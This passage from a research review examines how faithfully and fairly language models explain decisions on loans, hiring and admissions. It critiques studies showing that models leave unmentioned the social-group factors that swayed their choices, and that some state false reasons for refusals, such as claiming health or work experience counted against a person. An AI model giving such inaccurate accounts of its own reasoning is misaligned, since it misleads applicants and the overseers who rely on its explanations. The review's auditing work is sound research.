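Some of the attributions counted as false may be partly right, because the test treats a suggestion as non-influential even if it made the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway. The study also didn't involve social groups, and models' explanations may acknowledge the influence of a user's suggestion more or less often than that of an applicant's race.

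Training can reduce both errors. When Zhou, Sang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on corrected statements, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on a smaller test set. Training it to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning left the balanced accuracy of its final answers at 0.50, and loan applicants would normally see only the final answer.

Asking for an exact list of reasons doesn't prevent errors either. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and Kemal (2026) had eight models name the three factors that most influenced each output. When the models acted as advisers, about 58 percent of responses left a factor off the list that had more measured influence than one on it.

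### Unmentioned sex, race and religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where models' written explanations left out the influence of social groups on their decisions. Seven models screened applications for jobs, loans and university places. For each factor tested, another language model wrote two versions of every application, for example one from a man and one from a woman. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted decisions significantly and the models cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions.

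Across the three tasks and six of the models, all 22 flagged gender effects favoured women, and all 21 flagged effects of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Most effects were 2 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

That last figure exaggerates the omissions, because some decisions flip by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. The reported effect and p-value imply that about 350 of the 2,500 loan decisions flipped, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 were random, about 130 of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips due to religion. A perfectly faithful model would then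 cite religion in only 26 percent of the flipped cases, and the study would still flag it. The observed 12.4 percent is about half that, which is evidence of omission, but less than the raw figure suggests.

The study may also miss some unfaithful explanations because it counts a factor as cited even if the model dismisses it. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast called an applicant's background irrelevant to the loan. If the background did affect the decision, this denial is more misleading than not mentioning it, but it makes the model less likely to be flagged.

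Self-explanations can be useful even when they omit factors that affect a decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help other models predict what a model will do, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation can correctly describe how a model weighs income and debt, which determine the decision on most applications, but leave out the applicant's religion, which changes the decision in a few close cases.

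Luo and colleagues suggest changing the decision to fit the explanation. Their method removes from the input everything the first explanation didn't cite as a reason, then asks the model again. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation between a factor's influence and how often explanations cited it rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B. In a loan application, the method could delete a mention of the applicant's sex if the explanation didn't cite it, but would keep any cited feature that is a proxy for sex.

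### Putting SHAP scores into words

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* studies texts that explain another system's decision. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on each of four datasets without the protected features. They then selected 100 people per dataset who had received an unfavourable prediction, and linked each prediction to a decision:

| Dataset | Decision | Protected features |
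|---|---|---|
| German loan applicants | Loan refused | Sex, age, foreign worker |
| Saudi employees | Promotion refused | Gender, age, health problems |
| Portuguese students | Remedial classes assigned | Sex, age, health |
| US law students | Law school admission refused | Gender, race |

Five language models wrote the explanations: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B. Each prompt contained the person's features, the three features with the largest SHAP scores, and a 250-word limit.

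The researchers scored the texts on faithfulness, coverage and sentiment. Faithfulness here means that the text matches the prompt on the features' values, their order of importance, and whether each counted for or against the person. Coverage is which features the text mentions. Sentiment is the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by their sum.

Large language models wrote each text with the protected features disclosed, withheld, or disclosed with one of them changed, which allows five comparisons. Suppose Marta has been refused a four-year loan. The length of the loan and her low account balance count against her, but her credit history counts in her favour, although the dataset labels it "critical". The language model wrongly presents her credit history as a reason for the refusal. Jonas has no such label, and the model correctly says whether each of the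 three features counts for or against him. The model also writes more negatively when the prompt describes the applicant as a woman.

| Comparison | Texts compared | Correct directions | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Marta as a woman, Jonas as a man | 2 and 3 | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Indirect | Marta and Jonas, sex withheld | 2 and 3 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Disclosure | Marta as a woman, Marta with sex withheld | 2 and 2 | 0.10 and 0.20 |
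| Direct | Marta as a woman, Marta as a man | 2 and 2 | 0.10 and 0.20 |
| Value | Marta as a man, Jonas as a man | 2 and 3 | 0.20 and 0.20 |

The mistake about credit history occurs in every version of Marta's text, so her other features must cause it. The negative tone disappears when the prompt withholds her sex or describes her as a man, so the stated sex must cause it. The value comparison can also detect effects that the indirect comparison misses, such as a model that treats part-time work as a risk only for applicants it classifies as men. A real audit needs many applicants in each group, because any two people differ in many ways.

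### Errors caused by other features

The study found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, all in the three cheaper models. In the clearest case, one to five years of experience counted in favour of every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because longer experience sounds better. About 53 percent of the women had one to five years of experience, against 26 percent of the men. As a result, the explanations gave the right direction of the most important feature for only 37 percent of women, compared with 70 percent of men.

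The same error affected younger employees. When the prompt described employees aged 21 to 30 as older, the share with the right direction fell only from 34 to 32 percent. In the value comparison, the share was 31 percent for these relabelled employees and 68 percent for those who were actually older. The gap therefore came from the employees' other features, not from the stated age.

Withholding the protected features doesn't fix such errors and may add new ones. GPT-4o mini stated women's feature values correctly 95.6 percent of the time with the protected features disclosed, but only 84.2 percent with them withheld.

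### Differences caused by the protected feature

Gaps between groups in coverage and sentiment came mainly from the protected feature. When explaining law school rejections, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes added that race and gender had played no role. It did so for 38 percent of non-white applicants and 12 percent of white applicants. When the prompt described the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10 percent.

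The disclaimer is true, but it uses up part of the 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race and gender, and 28.0 percent when it left them out. The prompt may have encouraged the disclaimer, since it said that the random forest had not used race or gender.

Telling a language model about a person's characteristics can also lead it to write false explanations. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in its explanations for 27.9 percent of students in poor health and 1.8 percent of the others. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health affected the outcome, although health was not an input to the random forest. When the prompt described healthy students as being in bad health, the share of their explanations that mentioned health rose from 2 to 44 percent.

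GPT-4.1 wrote less positively for boys (average sentiment 0.37) than for girls (0.44). Describing the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. This change is small, because replacing one negative word with a positive one in a text with 20 positive or negative words would raise the score by 0.10. As an exception to the general pattern, Ministral wrote more negatively about women's loan applications even when the prompt described the women as men.

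The study reports 59 significant differences, but some could be due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple tests only within small batches, such as all the tests of one kind for one model and one protected feature. With roughly 800 batches, chance alone could produce a false finding in up to 40 of them. The total also counts some behaviour several times. Of the 17 coverage differences for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 16 concern the law school disclaimer or the space it takes up. The researchers found no clear mechanism for 6 of the 19 faithfulness differences. The cases described above are more convincing because several comparisons give similar results, or because the texts show what went wrong.

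The two most expensive models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, showed no significant differences between groups when the prompt omitted the protected features. These models with this prompt were the best combination in the study, although 100 people per dataset are too few to rule out small differences.

### Justifying a given decision

Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify decisions in hiring, medicine, credit or law that were already stated in the prompt. The study used 80 pairs of prompts, and the prompts in each pair differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group.

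All eight measures, including length, sentiment and hedging, showed significant differences, but this result is weak evidence of unfairness. Veldanda took the absolute difference within each pair and tested whether it was typically above zero. Two texts are rarely exactly the same length, so the test would probably also find a significant difference between two names from the same group, such as John and Peter. The study needed a baseline of same-group pairs.

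The signed differences are more informative. Explanations for women were 17 words longer on average than those for men and contained more distinct reasons. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer reasons than those for Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. Differences in sentiment were close to zero for every type of group.

The largest differences in response length may have a technical cause. Qwen3 32B sometimes wrote several paragraphs for one name and fewer than ten words for the other. Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens and deleted any hidden reasoning before scoring. If the reasoning used most of those tokens, little text would be left to score, whatever the person's name.

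Veldanda also proposes a stand-in for faithfulness. The model justifies the opposite decision in the same scenario, and software converts both texts into vectors:

score = 1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors

A high score means that the text changes a lot when the decision changes. The model didn't make the decision, so the score can't show whether the stated reasons influenced it, and invented justifications could score as high as honest ones.

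Equal scores are also hard to interpret. Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to treat everyone with equal detail and respect, reduced the gap in this score by 78 to 95 percent. But Veldanda acknowledges that the explanations may have become equally vague for everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the gaps in length or tone.

### Prompts, model versions and automated scoring

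Results like these are specific to a prompt and model version. In the study of SHAP explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the correct direction for 98.6 percent of features and GPT-4o mini for 71.2 percent, so a bank that switched language models could introduce or remove a gap without changing its lending system. The researchers tested only one prompt template, and a higher word limit might have left room for both the law school disclaimer and the missing features. But better instructions may not be enough. Matton and colleagues found that telling models to avoid stereotypes didn't make their explanations more faithful and sometimes made them less faithful.

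Most of the scoring is automatic too. A language model extracted the claims from the SHAP explanations, and a manual check of 100 texts found that it had extracted every claim correctly in 94. The researchers also checked the texts behind every significant difference, so extraction errors are more likely to have hidden differences than created them. Detecting whether a model cited race or gender is harder. The detector that Arcuschin and colleagues used agreed with human judgments 84 percent of the time, and it can miss indirect references, such as a club or hobby associated with one group.

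The sentiment scores come from a word list for product reviews, which counts "risk" as negative even in a neutral description of credit risk. Neither study that compared texts between groups asked people to read them, so it is unknown whether a difference of 17 words or 0.07 in sentiment would affect how well applicants understand a refusal.

### When wording should differ

Differences in wording between groups are sometimes acceptable. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* found that explanations mentioned good grades more often than poor ones, and that women in the law school data had good grades more often than men. Mentioning good grades is useful to the applicant. The researchers suggest that differences can be legitimate when they are caused by a person's other features, but generally not when they are caused by the protected feature alone.

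This is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't excuse false statements. GPT-4o mini's errors about work experience came entirely from people's other features, yet more women still received a wrong reason for a refusal.

The comparison between groups also works only if the system that made the decision didn't use the protected feature. The random forests never received race or sex, so an explanation that presented either as a cause would be false. When a language model makes the decision itself, its explanation should mention religion if religion changed the outcome, even if the wording then differs between groups.
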